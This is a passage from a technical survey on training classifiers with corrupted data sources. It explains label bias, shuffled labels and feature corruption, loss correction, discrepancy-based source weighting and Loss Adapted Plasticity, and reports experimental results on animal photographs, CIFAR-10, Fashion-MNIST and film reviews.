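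Their measure adds two quantities to discrepancy, with the aim of also making the model treat groups of people fairly. The first is the largest difference, over all predictors, between the two sources in how unequally a predictor treats two groups. The second compares the share of each source that belongs to a given group. The method needs two classifiers per pair of sources, or 2,550 for 51 sources, whereas comparing 59 sources with a reference set needs only 59 classifiers.

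The method was tested against errors that included flipped labels and shuffled group memberships. On the Adult census data, with two of five sources corrupted, its lowest accuracy across error types was 70.2%, compared with 66.2% for training on everything and 70.3% for training on only the clean sources. An earlier method, which removed a source only when theory guaranteed it was corrupt, hardly helped because that guarantee requires a lot of data.

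Iofinova and colleagues also point out that none of this is possible once the sources are merged. Without a record of which source each example came from, no algorithm can guarantee a model that is both accurate and fair when a fixed share of the data may have been changed arbitrarily.

### Two honest sources that look corrupted

The first hard case is a source that really contains only class 1, such as a gorilla sanctuary that contributes 500 photographs of black animals. Counting labels gives 100% "black", the same result as label bias would produce.

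Discrepancy also flags the sanctuary, even though its labels are correct. "Always black" makes no errors on the sanctuary's photographs but is wrong on a share 1 − π of the reference set, so the discrepancy is at least 1 − π, the value for label bias. It can be larger if one of the available predictors is right about gorillas but wrong about most other animals. The warning has some basis, because a source with no "not black" animals can't be used to measure how often a model makes false positives.

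Comparing the inputs helps distinguish the two sources, but the correctly labeled source is the one that looks unusual, because it contains only gorillas. The source with label bias looks normal because it contains the usual mixture of animals. Comparing predictions with labels distinguishes them more clearly. A good model trained on the reference set agrees with nearly all the sanctuary's labels but disagrees with about 60% of the labels in a biased source if π = 0.4.

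If the reference set has too few gorillas to train a good model, a person can look at a few photographs instead. The chance that ten random photographs from a biased source all show black animals is π¹⁰, which is about one in 10,000 when π = 0.4 and 35% when π = 0.9. When π = 0.9, the person would need to look at 44 photographs to bring the chance below 1%.

In the second case, which is harder, a clinic serves mostly people from a minority group that is rare in the reference set. The clinic's measurements and base rate may differ from those in the reference set, and a model trained on the reference set may be less accurate there. If the model is wrong for 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, it disagrees with 30% of the clinic's labels, the same rate as for the bad source in the example above, where half of the examples were corrupt. The clinic could fail all four checks even if its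 data contained no errors.

Capstick and colleagues warn that what looks like noise may come from observations of minority groups, and that ignoring this can bias the model's predictions. The method of Iofinova and colleagues compares group shares, which would flag the clinic directly. It also keeps only about half of the sources, even if all are clean. They tested it on census data from 51 regions of the United States, which differ even without corruption. With up to 20 of the 51 corrupted, the model was about as accurate and as fair as one trained on only the clean regions. But they measured fairness between men and women, which doesn't show how well the model worked for people in the regions that the method left out.

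Cross-validation within each source can distinguish the clinic from a source with shuffled labels. If a model trained on the clinic's data predicts the clinic's labels with 10% error, those labels follow a consistent pattern. The predictions of a model trained on a half-shuffled source would fail to match about 30% of that source's labels, because the features don't predict the shuffled ones.

A source with permuted features also passes that test, because its labels are still predictable. The learner can then try reordering the columns. If one order makes the source closely match the reference set, the features were probably permuted. If no order does, the people in the source may really differ from those in the reference set.

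Biased labels can be as consistent as correct ones. If a clinic's doctors systematically missed a disease in one group of patients, a model could learn to predict their mistakes, and the data alone would not show whether the group had less disease or the doctors had missed more of its cases. Someone would have to retest a sample of the patients to find out.

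## Training on corrupted data: corrected losses and weighted sources

Researchers who can't repair corrupted examples can still change how they train a model on them. If they know how the labels were corrupted, they can adjust the loss so that the errors cancel out on average. Otherwise, they can give less weight to sources that look unreliable.

### Correcting the loss for wrong labels

Training on corrupted labels amounts to training on clean labels with a different loss. Loss correction works backwards from this, by choosing a loss for the corrupted data that amounts to the original loss on clean data. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* proves that such a loss exists whenever the kernel has a left inverse. Let T be the kernel's matrix and R a matrix that undoes it, so that RT is the identity. Write the clean distribution as a vector P and the loss as a vector ℓ, with one entry per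 label. The average clean loss is then

ℓ · P = ℓ · (RTP) = (Rᵀℓ) · (TP).

TP is the corrupted distribution, so the corrected loss Rᵀℓ has the same average on corrupted data as ℓ has on clean data.

For two classes, let ρ₁ and ρ₀ again be the rates at which labels flip in class 1 and class 0. Write ℓ(1) and ℓ(0) for the loss of a prediction when the label is 1 or 0. The corrected losses, which Natarajan and colleagues introduced, are

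ℓ̃(1) = [(1 − ρ₀)ℓ(1) − ρ₁ℓ(0)] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀),

ℓ̃(0) = [(1 − ρ₁)ℓ(0) − ρ₀ℓ(1)] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀).

Label bias at rate p has ρ₁ = 0 and ρ₀ = p. The loss for a recorded 1 stays the same, and the loss for a recorded 0 becomes [ℓ(0) − pℓ(1)]/(1 − p). If p = 0.5 and each mistake costs 1, the corrected losses are:

| | Recorded "black" | Recorded "not black" |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts "black" | 0 | 2 |
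| Model predicts "not black" | 1 | −1 |

Half of the "not black" labels have been overwritten, so a mistake on one of the remaining ones counts double. The −1 compensates for the cases where the model correctly predicts "not black" but the label has been overwritten.

In the one-pixel source, label bias at p = 0.5 changes the expected counts to 210 dark "black", 30 dark "not black", 140 pale "black" and 120 pale "not black". On these labels, the rule "always black" has an error of 30% and the better rule, "dark means black", has an error of 34%, so an ordinary learner would choose "always black". The corrected loss of each rule equals its error on clean data. For "always black" it is 150 × 2 = 300, or 60% of 500, and for "dark means black" it is 30 × 2 + 140 × 1 − 120 × 1 = 80, or 16%.

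A learner that estimates probabilities can correct those instead. Let η̃ be the probability of class 1 in the corrupted data for examples with given features, and η the clean probability. Label bias gives η̃ = (1 − p)η + p, and therefore

η = (η̃ − p)/(1 − p).

For the dark photographs, η̃ is 210/240 = 0.875, so η = 0.375/0.5 = 0.75, which is the clean value. For the pale ones, η̃ is 0.54 and η is 0.08.

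For shuffled labels at rate p, the replacement label is 1 with probability π, so

η = (η̃ − pπ)/(1 − p).

With p = 0.5 and π = 0.4, the dark photographs have η̃ = 0.575, and (0.575 − 0.2)/0.5 is again 0.75.

Dividing by 1 − p magnifies chance errors in η̃. The table shows the typical error in the estimate of η for the 260 pale photographs, where the true η is 8%.

| p | Multiplier 1/(1 − p) | Error under label bias | Error under shuffling |
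|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 points | 5 points |
| 0.8 | 5 | 12 points | 15 points |
| 0.9 | 10 | 18 points | 30 points |
| 0.99 | 100 | 59 points | 303 points |

Under heavy shuffling, the error grows in proportion to the multiplier because η̃ is always off by about 3 points. The error grows more slowly under heavy label bias because nearly every recorded label is 1 and η̃ varies less. At p = 1, the matrix has no inverse and both formulas divide by zero, so no corrected loss exists.

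If the classes are balanced, correcting for shuffled labels makes no difference to a learner that minimizes the number of mistakes, because the corrected loss, (ℓ − p/2)/(1 − p), ranks all models as before. The correction does help a learner that uses the logistic loss, because wrong labels add a penalty on confident predictions and the correction removes it.

Corrected losses can be negative, as the −1 in the table shows, and this can cause trouble in training. Under label bias, the corrected logistic loss for a recorded "not black" is ln(1 + eᵗ) + tp/(1 − p), where t is the model's score for "black". It falls without limit as t becomes more negative. This is rarely a problem for a linear model, because lowering t for one pale photograph also lowers it for similar ones recorded as "black", whose loss then rises. But a large network that can memorise single photographs could drive the loss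 towards minus infinity. The corrected logistic loss is still convex, so a linear model has no local minima that aren't global.

### Estimating the rate

With a reference set, the learner can estimate the rate of label bias, p, by counting labels. If 40% of the reference set and 70% of the source are labeled "black", then p = (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5. With 500 examples in each, this estimate is typically off by about 0.04.

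Shuffling doesn't change how many examples have each label, so the learner has to estimate p, the fraction of labels shuffled, by comparing predictions with labels. Suppose the rule "dark means black" disagrees with 16% of clean labels and 50% of fully shuffled ones. If it disagrees with 33% of a source's labels, halfway between the two, p is about 0.5.

The learner can sometimes estimate p without a reference set. If some photographs are certainly of black animals and others certainly not, η runs from 0 to 1. Under either corruption, η̃ then covers a range of width 1 − p, from p to 1 for label bias and from pπ to 1 − p(1 − π) for shuffling. The learner can therefore estimate p from the range of η̃, but the estimate is too high when no photograph is that clear. In the one-pixel source with half label bias, the lowest η̃ is 0.54, so the learner would estimate p as 0.54 instead of 0.5.

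Small errors in p often do no harm. In that source, any estimate between 0.08 and 0.75 still leads to "dark means black". But both estimates require the learner to know which corruption occurred. Iacovissi and colleagues note that researchers can estimate kernels from corrupted data in some cases, but the general question is still open.

Loss correction doesn't require knowing which source an example came from. If half of the sources have full label bias, those sources can't be corrected individually, but the merged data have a label bias rate of qp = 0.5, so the formulas apply.

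### What a corrected source is worth

Suppose half (p = 0.5) of a source's n = 500 labels have been overwritten with "black". *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* gives an upper bound on the learner's error that is proportional to the largest corrected loss divided by √n. The largest corrected loss is 2, so by this bound the source is equivalent to 500/2² = 125 clean examples. The paper also shows that a standard lower bound on the error of any learning algorithm rises to its value for (1 − p)n = 250 clean examples. The true equivalent may lie anywhere between 125 and 250.

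Such figures were meant to help people decide which data to buy. The proposed rule is to multiply the price of an example by the square of the largest corrected loss and buy the data with the lowest result first. If clean labels cost 10 cents each, half-biased ones are worth buying below 2.5 cents. A similar rule based on the lower bound puts the limit at 5 cents, so the theory gives no clear answer for prices between 2.5 and 5 cents.

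Scott and Zhang (2019), in *Learning from Multiple Corrupted Sources, with Application to Learning from Label Proportions*, studied a learner that corrects each source's loss separately and then takes a weighted average. Their error bound is lowest when source i, with nᵢ examples, gets a weight proportional to

nᵢ(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)² / (1 + |ρ₁ − ρ₀|)².

A clean source of 500 examples scores 500. If the classes are balanced and half the labels are shuffled, it scores 125. With half label bias it scores 56, because the denominator is larger when errors are one-sided. The 56 is lower than the 125 above because this bound depends on how steeply the corrected loss can change, which lets it cover unbounded losses such as the logistic loss.

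The paper's own example has ten sources of 100 examples each, nine with 1% of labels flipped and one with 49% flipped. The bound is about 15 times larger with equal weights than with the best weights. The bad source's 100 examples are together worth only 0.04 clean examples, so its best weight is nearly zero and deleting it would work just as well.

These weights depend on known error rates and independent sources. Crowdsourced labels are often not independent, because several workers label the same pictures.

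### Why corrupted features are harder

The corrected loss for a wrong label can be computed from only the model's prediction and the recorded label, but the corrected loss for corrupted features also requires what the model would have predicted from the original features.

If the corruption follows a fixed, reversible rule, such as a permutation or a channel swap, the learner can undo it on each example before training. Correcting the loss is then the same as repairing the data.

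Random damage is harder to correct. Take the one-pixel source in which the pixel goes dead with probability 0.3. The inverse of that kernel has entries 1.21 and −0.21, so the corrected loss for a dark photograph with label y is

1.21 × ℓ(h(dark), y) − 0.21 × ℓ(h(pale), y).

This gives "dark means black" an error of 16% again, instead of the 26% measured on the damaged data. But it evaluates the model on both possible pixels, and it can magnify the loss by a factor of 1.21 + 0.21 ≈ 1.43. With 100 such pixels, each independently damaged, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible originals and the factor is 1.43¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵, which no training set is large enough to average out.

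Iacovissi and colleagues replace this inverse with one from Bayes' rule. For a clean example z and a corrupted example z′, it is

κ†(z | z′) = P(z) κ(z′ | z) / P′(z′),

where κ is the kernel and P and P′ are the clean and corrupted distributions. This "cleaning kernel" gives the probability that each clean example lies behind the corrupted one. It always exists and never has negative entries, so a positive loss stays positive.

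In the dead pixel example, the damaged source has on average 44 pale photographs labelled "black", 27 of which were originally dark. The corrected loss for such a photograph is therefore 61% of the loss for a dark pixel plus 39% of the loss for a pale one. For a pale photograph labelled "not black", the chance that it was originally dark is only 4%. Working out the pixel's original value therefore requires the label, even though the label had no effect on whether the pixel went dead.

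Their general formula covers features and labels together. Let τ and λ be the parts of the cleaning kernel that restore the features and the label. The corrected loss is

ℓ̃(h, x′, y′) = E[Σ λ(y | x′, y′) ℓ(h(x), y)],

where the sum runs over the possible labels y and the average is over originals x drawn from τ(x | x′, y′). The paper gives a version for each type of joint corruption, and the versions differ only in whether τ and λ depend on x′, on y′ or on both. If only the labels are corrupted, x equals x′ and the average disappears.

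The corrected loss depends on the whole model h, not just on its output for x′. Iacovissi and colleagues use a small neural network to show that this dependence is unavoidable. The network gives the same output for two corrupted inputs but different outputs for their originals. A loss based only on the output and the label would be the same for both inputs given the same label, although their clean losses differ. The formula also requires that a best predictor exists and that the cleaning kernel splits into separate parts for features and labels. The kernel may not split this way even when the corruption does.

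The larger problem is that the cleaning kernel contains the clean distribution P. The paper's simplest formula for label noise uses only the recorded label, and its worked example needs only the clean class shares. The recorded label and class shares aren't enough for the one-pixel source. With half label bias, 57% of all photographs recorded as "black" show black animals, but this rises to 86% for dark photographs and falls to 14% for pale ones. Using 57% for both would give "dark means black" a corrected error of 40% instead of 16%. Finding the 86% and the 14% requires knowing η, which the learner is trying to learn.

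An older method, importance weighting, multiplies each example's loss by how much more common the example is in clean data than in corrupted data. It also requires knowing or estimating something about the clean distribution, and every clean example must have some chance of appearing in the corrupted data. A source that contains only blurred pictures doesn't meet this second condition, because it has no sharp ones to give more weight to.

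### What theory says about unknown feature noise

Theorists have studied how well a learner can do when the noise rates of its features are unknown. They mostly use the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, in which the learner must, for any given ε and δ, find a rule with clean error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The features are binary, and random noise flips some of their values but leaves the labels correct.

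Goldman and Sloane (1992), in *Can PAC Learning Algorithms Tolerate Random Attribute Noise?*, proved that a learner can learn monomials (rules such as "has fur and not stripes") when every feature flips independently at the same rate, as long as that rate is below one half. The learner doesn't need to know the rate. They also proved that no algorithm can tolerate more than a very small amount of noise when each feature has its own unknown rate. Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon (2001), in *Uniform-Distribution Attribute Noise Learnability*, give this limit as 2ε, where ε is the error allowed in the learned rule. More computing time or more examples would not raise the limit.

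A case with two features shows where 2ε comes from. Suppose the labels are evenly split and each recorded feature matches the label 90% of the time, independently of the other. There are two possible explanations:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | equals the label, but 10% of values were recorded wrongly | recorded correctly, but really differs from the label 10% of the time |
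| Explanation B | recorded correctly, but really differs from the label 10% of the time | equals the label, but 10% of values were recorded wrongly |

Both explanations produce exactly the same data. The two features disagree on 10% of clean examples, and when they do, feature 1 is right under A and feature 2 is right under B. Any rule the learner picks is therefore wrong on at least 5% of clean examples under at least one of the explanations. So at a noise rate of 10%, no learner can guarantee an error below 5%.

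If both features had the same noise rate, the one that determines the label would match it more often, and the learner could identify it. A few clean examples would also let the learner identify it, since that feature would always match the label in them. The impossibility result therefore doesn't apply to a learner with a reference set.

Bshouty and colleagues report that Decatur and Gennaro found efficient algorithms for learning monomials when the learner knows the noise rates, or upper bounds on them. The same algorithms handle k-DNF rules, which are satisfied when any one of several combinations of at most k conditions is met.

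But some rules can't be learned even then. A parity rule's answer depends on whether an odd number of certain features are "yes", so flipping any one of them reverses it. Bshouty and colleagues proved that parity rules are not learnable from uniformly distributed examples, even with known noise, unless some particular pattern of flips has a non-negligible probability. If 50 features each flip 15% of the time, the correlation between the recorded parity and the label is 0.7⁵⁰, or about 2 in 100 million. The same exponential dependence on the number of features made the corrected loss useless for 100 pixels.

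Less is certain about noise that an adversary chooses. In *Corrigendum to Types of Noise in Data for Concept Learning*, Sloan (1992) withdrew an earlier claim to have an efficient algorithm for k-DNF rules under malicious feature noise, and said that whether one exists is an open question.

These are worst-case results about simple logical rules. Photographs have many features with overlapping information, so a few unreliable features rarely leave a learner with two equally good explanations.

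### Weighting sources with a reference set

Konstantinov and Lampert avoid modelling the corruption at all. Their learner gives source i a weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and picks the predictor ĥ with the lowest weighted average loss. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

err(ĥ) ≤ err(h\*) + 4 Σ αᵢRᵢ + 2 Σ αᵢdᵢ + 6M √(ln(4/δ)/2) √(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ).

Here err is the expected loss on clean data and h\* is the best available predictor, so no choice of weights can reduce the err(h\*) term.

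Rᵢ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the predictors fit noise. Each of the source's examples gets a random sign, and Rᵢ is the closest match between any predictor's losses and those signs, averaged over many draws. A richer set of predictors has a higher Rᵢ.

The third term contains dᵢ, the discrepancy between source i and clean data, so giving weight to a source that differs from clean data raises the bound. The last term covers sampling error, with M as the largest possible loss and mᵢ as the number of examples in source i. This term is smallest when every example has equal weight.

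Weights that lower one of the last two terms tend to raise the other. With δ = 0.05, M = 1 and 60 equally weighted groups of 500, the sampling term is 0.05. If ten of the groups have a discrepancy of 0.5, the discrepancy term adds 2 × (10/60) × 0.5 = 0.17. Dropping those ten groups removes this 0.17 and raises the sampling term by only about 0.005, whereas using the reference set alone would raise the sampling term to 0.40. Actual errors are usually much lower than such bounds, but the comparison shows that the weights should limit the influence of high-discrepancy groups while still drawing on many samples.

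The algorithm has three steps. It measures the discrepancy d̂ᵢ between each source and the reference set, chooses the weights that minimise

Σ αᵢd̂ᵢ + λ √(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ),

and trains on the weighted data. Konstantinov and Lampert leave out the complexity term because the usual estimates of Rᵢ are the same for every source. They choose λ by cross-validation on the reference set. A very large λ gives every example equal weight, as in pooled training. As λ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the source with the lowest discrepancy, which is the reference set itself if the learner includes it.

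Take two sources of 500 examples, one with discrepancy 0 and the other with discrepancy d. If the second gets weight α, the objective is

αd + (λ/√500) √((1 − α)² + α²).

At α = 0, a small increase in α raises the first part at rate d and lowers the second at rate λ/√500. The objective is convex, so the second source gets no weight exactly when λ/√500 is at most d. Otherwise, with s = d√500/λ, its weight is

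α = ½ (1 − s/√(2 − s²)).

If λ = 4.47, then λ/√500 = 0.2 and the weights are:

| Discrepancy d | Weight of the second source |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 41% |
| 0.10 | 31% |
| 0.15 | 19% |
| 0.20 or more | 0% |

If the label is a fixed function of the features and the classes are balanced, a source with a fifth of its labels shuffled has d = 0.10, so it would keep 31% of the weight. A source with all its labels shuffled has d = 0.50 and would get no weight.

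The cutoff falls as clean data accumulate, because a learner with plenty of clean data has little to gain from a doubtful source. With k clean sources of 500 examples each instead of one, a bad source gets no weight once d reaches λ/√(500k). For k = 50 and the same λ, the cutoff is 0.03.

Small samples distort the weights because overfitting can inflate the measured discrepancies of the other sources but not that of the reference set, whose discrepancy from itself is exactly zero. If every discrepancy were too high by the same amount, the weights would not change, since they always add up to 1. But if clean sources appear to have a discrepancy of 0.26, as in the earlier least-squares example, the reference set gets too much weight unless cross-validation picks a larger λ. The theorem also treats the weights as fixed in advance, whereas the algorithm chooses them from the same data, so the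 bound motivates the method but does not fully guarantee it.

Unlike methods that compare sources with one another, this one makes no assumption about how many sources are corrupt. If all of them are, the learner can fall back on the reference set. But the method depends heavily on that set and will reject uncorrupted sources that the set doesn't represent. It also treats all examples in a source alike and never repairs data, so a source with every label reversed would get zero weight even though it would be easy to repair.

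### Loss Adapted Plasticity

Loss Adapted Plasticity, a method from Capstick and colleagues, needs no reference set. It counts how often each source's recent losses are unusually high, and uses these counts to reduce the influence of suspicious sources before the network memorises their wrong labels.

Each source s has a counter Cₛ, which starts at zero, and a list of its 25 most recent average losses. In the 2025 version of the paper, the method updates the counter and the model as follows:

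1. Compute the mean μₛ of the source's own list.
2. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the other sources' losses, giving each of those sources the weight 1 − tanh²(0.005C), where C is its own counter.
3. If μₛ is greater than μ + 0.8σ, add 1 to Cₛ. Otherwise subtract 1, but never go below zero.
4. Multiply the source's contribution to the model's next update by 1 − tanh²(0.005Cₛ).

The weights in step 2 stop sources that already look bad from raising the standard for everyone else. The function in step 4 hardly changes near zero, so a clean source that occasionally looks bad loses almost nothing:

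| Counter Cₛ | Share of the source's influence that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 200 | 42% |
| 400 | 7% |
| 600 | 1% |

A source that fails the test at every step loses half its influence after about 176 steps. With 30,000 examples in batches of 128, one pass through the data takes 234 steps, so the source loses half its influence during the first pass. It has almost none left by the end of the third. A less noisy source fails the test less often and keeps its influence for longer. Capstick and colleagues intended this, because the network can learn something from even a noisy source early in training.

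The method fails if the corrupted labels are easier to fit than the clean ones, which can happen with label bias. Suppose that some of ten sources have full label bias, and a model has learned the merged probabilities of the one-pixel data exactly. Its average logistic losses are:

| Biased sources | Loss on a biased source | Loss on a clean source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

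With four biased sources, the clean sources have the higher loss, so the method may suppress them even though they are still the majority. Clean labels are hard to fit here because the pixel predicts them poorly, while "always black" is easy to fit. With more informative features, the losses would swap later. If the network memorises a source's wrong labels before that source's counter has grown, the loss drops and the counter falls back towards zero.

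### Choosing between correction, weighting, discarding and repair

| Method | What the learner needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected loss | the type of label corruption and its rates | rates near the point where the inverse vanishes; most random damage to features |
| Weights based on discrepancy | a clean reference set and the source of each example | a small or unrepresentative reference set; predictors that can fit any labels |
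| Loss Adapted Plasticity | the source of each example and mostly clean sources | corrupted labels that are easy to fit; honest sources that are hard to fit; sources that are all equally noisy |

Discarding a corrupted source makes sense when clean data are plentiful. Ten sources of 500 examples each, with half label bias, are worth 556 clean examples by Scott and Zhang's measure. That would add only 2% to a set of 25,000 clean examples, which may not justify the risk of misestimating the corruption rate. It would more than double a reference set of 500. At p = 1, the labels add nothing to either set.

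Knowing which labels the corruption overwrote helps even more. If bias overwrote half the labels in a source of 500 examples, deleting exactly those labels leaves 250 clean examples, compared with 56 if the learner knows only the corruption rate. A log that shows when a faulty program was running can therefore help more than a sophisticated loss.

Repairing the data is the best choice when the corruption destroyed no information. A method based on discrepancy would probably give little or no weight to a source with permuted features, but a single photograph available in both the original and permuted feature order can be enough to restore all 500 examples. Relabelling also works when the pictures are intact. By the same measure, having a person relabel 56 photographs from the half-biased source gains about as much as correcting the loss on all 500.

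## How much harm each corruption does in experiments

In the 2019 experiments with animal photographs, label bias harmed pooled training the most. Permuted features and swapped colour channels did more harm than blur and dead pixels. This is odd, because anyone who knows the rule can undo a permutation or a swap exactly, while blur and dead pixels destroy information. The corruptions ranked differently in experiments with other models, which helps to explain this result.

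### Six corruptions of the same photographs

Konstantinov and Lampert tested every corruption on all 85 yes-or-no tasks, using linear classifiers on fixed ResNet-50 features. For each task, corruption and number of corrupted sources, they ran the experiment 100 times, each time randomly dividing the photographs anew into 60 groups of 500. They compared the average test error of pooled training with that of their source weighting.

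A task counted as a clear win for weighting if weighting's average error was lower than pooled training's by more than the sum of their standard deviations over the 100 runs. For example, if pooled training had an average error of 12% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and weighting had 10% with a standard deviation of 0.7, the task would count because the gap of 2 points exceeds 1.5. If weighting had averaged 11%, the gap of 1 point would be too small.

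The table shows the number of clear wins out of 85 when the corruption altered every example in the affected sources.

| Corrupted sources | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | 61 | 82 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 |
| Shuffled labels | 4 | 51 | 69 | 74 | 82 | 79 |
| Permuted features | 39 | 60 | 68 | 73 | 77 | 85 |
| Blur | 0 | 2 | 26 | 53 | 66 | 78 |
| Dead pixels | 0 | 12 | 44 | 70 | 74 | 78 |
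| Red and blue swapped | 11 | 60 | 78 | 83 | 84 | 80 |

Pooled training never clearly beat weighting on any task. The corruptions differ most when few sources are bad. With 10 corrupted sources, weighting had 39 clear wins for permuted features and none for blur, but with 50 the counts were much closer, at 77 and 66. For shuffled labels, its clear wins rose from 4 with 10 corrupted sources to 51 with 20, perhaps because a weaker signal matters little until the decision threshold also shifts on the unbalanced tasks.

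When the corruption altered only half of the examples in each affected source, the counts were lower:

| Corrupted sources | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | 0 | 52 | 73 | 82 | 84 | 84 |
| Shuffled labels | 0 | 0 | 9 | 31 | 47 | 49 |
| Permuted features | 0 | 26 | 51 | 57 | 57 | 0 |
| Blur | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dead pixels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red and blue swapped | 0 | 4 | 25 | 45 | 53 | 35 |

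When corruption altered a fifth of the examples, weighting almost never had a clear advantage. Its highest count of clear wins was 2 of 85, for label bias in 55 sources, and it had none for the other five corruptions.

### What the counts measure

These counts measure how often weighting helps, and the harm to pooled training has to be inferred from them. Three of the settings show how far apart the two can be. Corrupting 10 sources completely, 20 sources by half or 50 sources by a fifth always alters 5,000 of the 30,000 photographs. Pooled training ignores the boundaries between sources, so it faces essentially the same data in all three settings and should suffer the same harm. The counts are very different:

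| Corrupted sources | Share altered in each | Label bias | Shuffled labels | Permuted features | Blur | Dead pixels | Red and blue swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | all | 61 | 4 | 39 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 20 | half | 52 | 0 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 50 | a fifth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first setting, weighting can exclude 10 bad groups and keep 50 clean ones. In the last, only 10 groups are fully clean, and excluding the others would discard four good photographs for every bad one. The low counts for lightly corrupted sources therefore don't show that light corruption is harmless.

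The number of clear wins can fall as the damage grows. With half of the examples altered, permuted features gave 57 clear wins with 50 corrupted sources but none with 59, because the reference set was then the only clean source left to weight more heavily.

The standard for a clear win is also strict. If both standard deviations are 1 point, the gap must exceed 2 points. The standard error of the difference between two averages of 100 independent runs would be 0.14 points, so a gap of 2 points is 14 standard errors. Blur could make pooled training slightly worse on every task and still have a count of zero. The required gap also grows if the corruption makes results vary more between runs. Tahmassebpur and colleagues found that results on noisy pictures varied most at intermediate noise levels and less when the noise was nearly total.

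A more direct measure of the harm is whether the sources are still worth using when all 59 are corrupted. For the same experiments, the next table shows on how many of the 85 tasks weighting clearly beat a model trained on the 500 reference photographs alone.

| All 59 sources corrupted | A fifth of examples altered | Half altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled labels | 73 | 17 | 0 |
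| Permuted features | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| Blur | 84 | 67 | 0 |
| Dead pixels | 83 | 62 | 0 |
| Red and blue swapped | 75 | 10 | 0 |

In the middle column, the sources always contain 14,750 clean photographs and 14,750 altered ones. This mixture clearly improved on the reference set for most tasks when the corruption was blur or dead pixels, but for none when it was label bias or permuted features. So comparing weighting with pooling does not fully explain the odd ordering.

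### Networks that learn their own features

Capstick and colleagues tested Loss Adapted Plasticity, their method for reducing the influence of sources with high losses, on a different set of corruptions. They trained the whole network on the corrupted data. They split each training set into ten equal sources and corrupted every example in four of the sources for CIFAR-10 and six for Fashion-MNIST. The figures below are average accuracies on clean test pictures over ten runs, taken from the 2025 version of their paper.

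| Corruption | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, with their method | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary training | Fashion-MNIST, with their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 67.8% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Pieces of the picture shuffled | 63.8% | 64.2% | 76.9% | 81.0% |
| Picture replaced by noise | 61.1% | 61.5% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| Noise added to the picture | 57.5% | 59.6% | 78.1% | 80.0% |
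| Random labels | 57.5% | 62.7% | 73.5% | 77.9% |
| Labels shuffled within a batch | 57.5% | 63.1% | 81.3% | 81.5% |
| One label for a whole batch | 51.8% | 63.2% | 77.6% | 79.3% |

A batch is the group of examples that the network processes before each update, which is 128 pictures in the CIFAR-10 runs. In the last row, every picture in a corrupted batch gets the same label, chosen at random from the labels in that batch. Within one batch this is label bias, but the favoured class changes from batch to batch, so the source as a whole doesn't favour any class.

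Part of the damage in that row came from how the experimenters formed the batches. To allow comparison with a method that needs separate sources, they filled each batch with pictures from only one source, so a corrupted batch pushed the whole network towards a single class. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with several sources in each batch, accuracy was 69.5% on clean data and 59.9% with one label per batch, a drop of 9.5 points instead of 16.1. With random labels, the drop was 8.6 points instead of 10.4.

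On CIFAR-10, the method recovered 71% of the accuracy lost to one label per batch and about half of the loss from random or shuffled labels. It recovered 20% of the loss from added noise and around a tenth or less for the other two picture corruptions, where the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. The best recovered accuracies are all between 62% and 65%. This may be close to what the six clean sources can achieve, but the published comparison doesn't include a network trained only on them. If so, the shuffled pieces did little harm beyond replacing clean pictures, so there was almost nothing for the method to recover.

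Shuffling the pieces was the mildest corruption on CIFAR-10 but the second worst on Fashion-MNIST, after random labels. The experiments used different networks, which probably explains much of the change. For CIFAR-10, Capstick and colleagues used a small convolutional network, which can recognise a wheel or an ear anywhere in the picture. For Fashion-MNIST, they used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 16 units and a separate weight for every pixel position. When a sleeve moves to where the collar should be, such a network learns the wrong association for those pixels. Capstick and colleagues don't say whether they shuffled the pieces of every picture into the same order, so this corruption may not correspond exactly to permuted features.

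Random labels and labels shuffled within a batch both gave 57.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on Fashion-MNIST they gave 73.5% and 81.3% respectively. The two would be expected to do similar harm, because with ten equally common classes each leaves about nine in ten labels wrong. The random-label accuracy on Fashion-MNIST had a standard deviation of 5.8 points between runs, but over ten runs that is not enough to explain the gap. Small differences in how a corruption is generated can evidently affect accuracy as much as the type of corruption does.

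As in the 2019 experiments, a method that evaluates whole sources helps most when every example in the bad sources is corrupted. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Capstick and colleagues corrupted six of the ten sources with one label per batch and combined their method with an existing technique for noisy data. Compared with that technique alone, the combination raised accuracy by 11.6% when every example in those sources was altered, by 3.7% when three quarters were, and by less than 0.5% when half or a quarter were.

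Their experiment with film reviews shows that the damage depends on the task. A network read each review's words in order and predicted whether the review was positive or negative. Its accuracy was 82.8% when trained on clean data and 83.5% when the words were shuffled in four of the ten sources, a difference well within the variation between runs. Random labels in those sources lowered accuracy to 65.0%, and Loss Adapted Plasticity raised it to 72.0%. Capstick and colleagues point out that a shuffled review still contains words such as "good" and "bad". Shuffling would presumably do much more harm in a task that depends on word order, such as telling who defeated whom.

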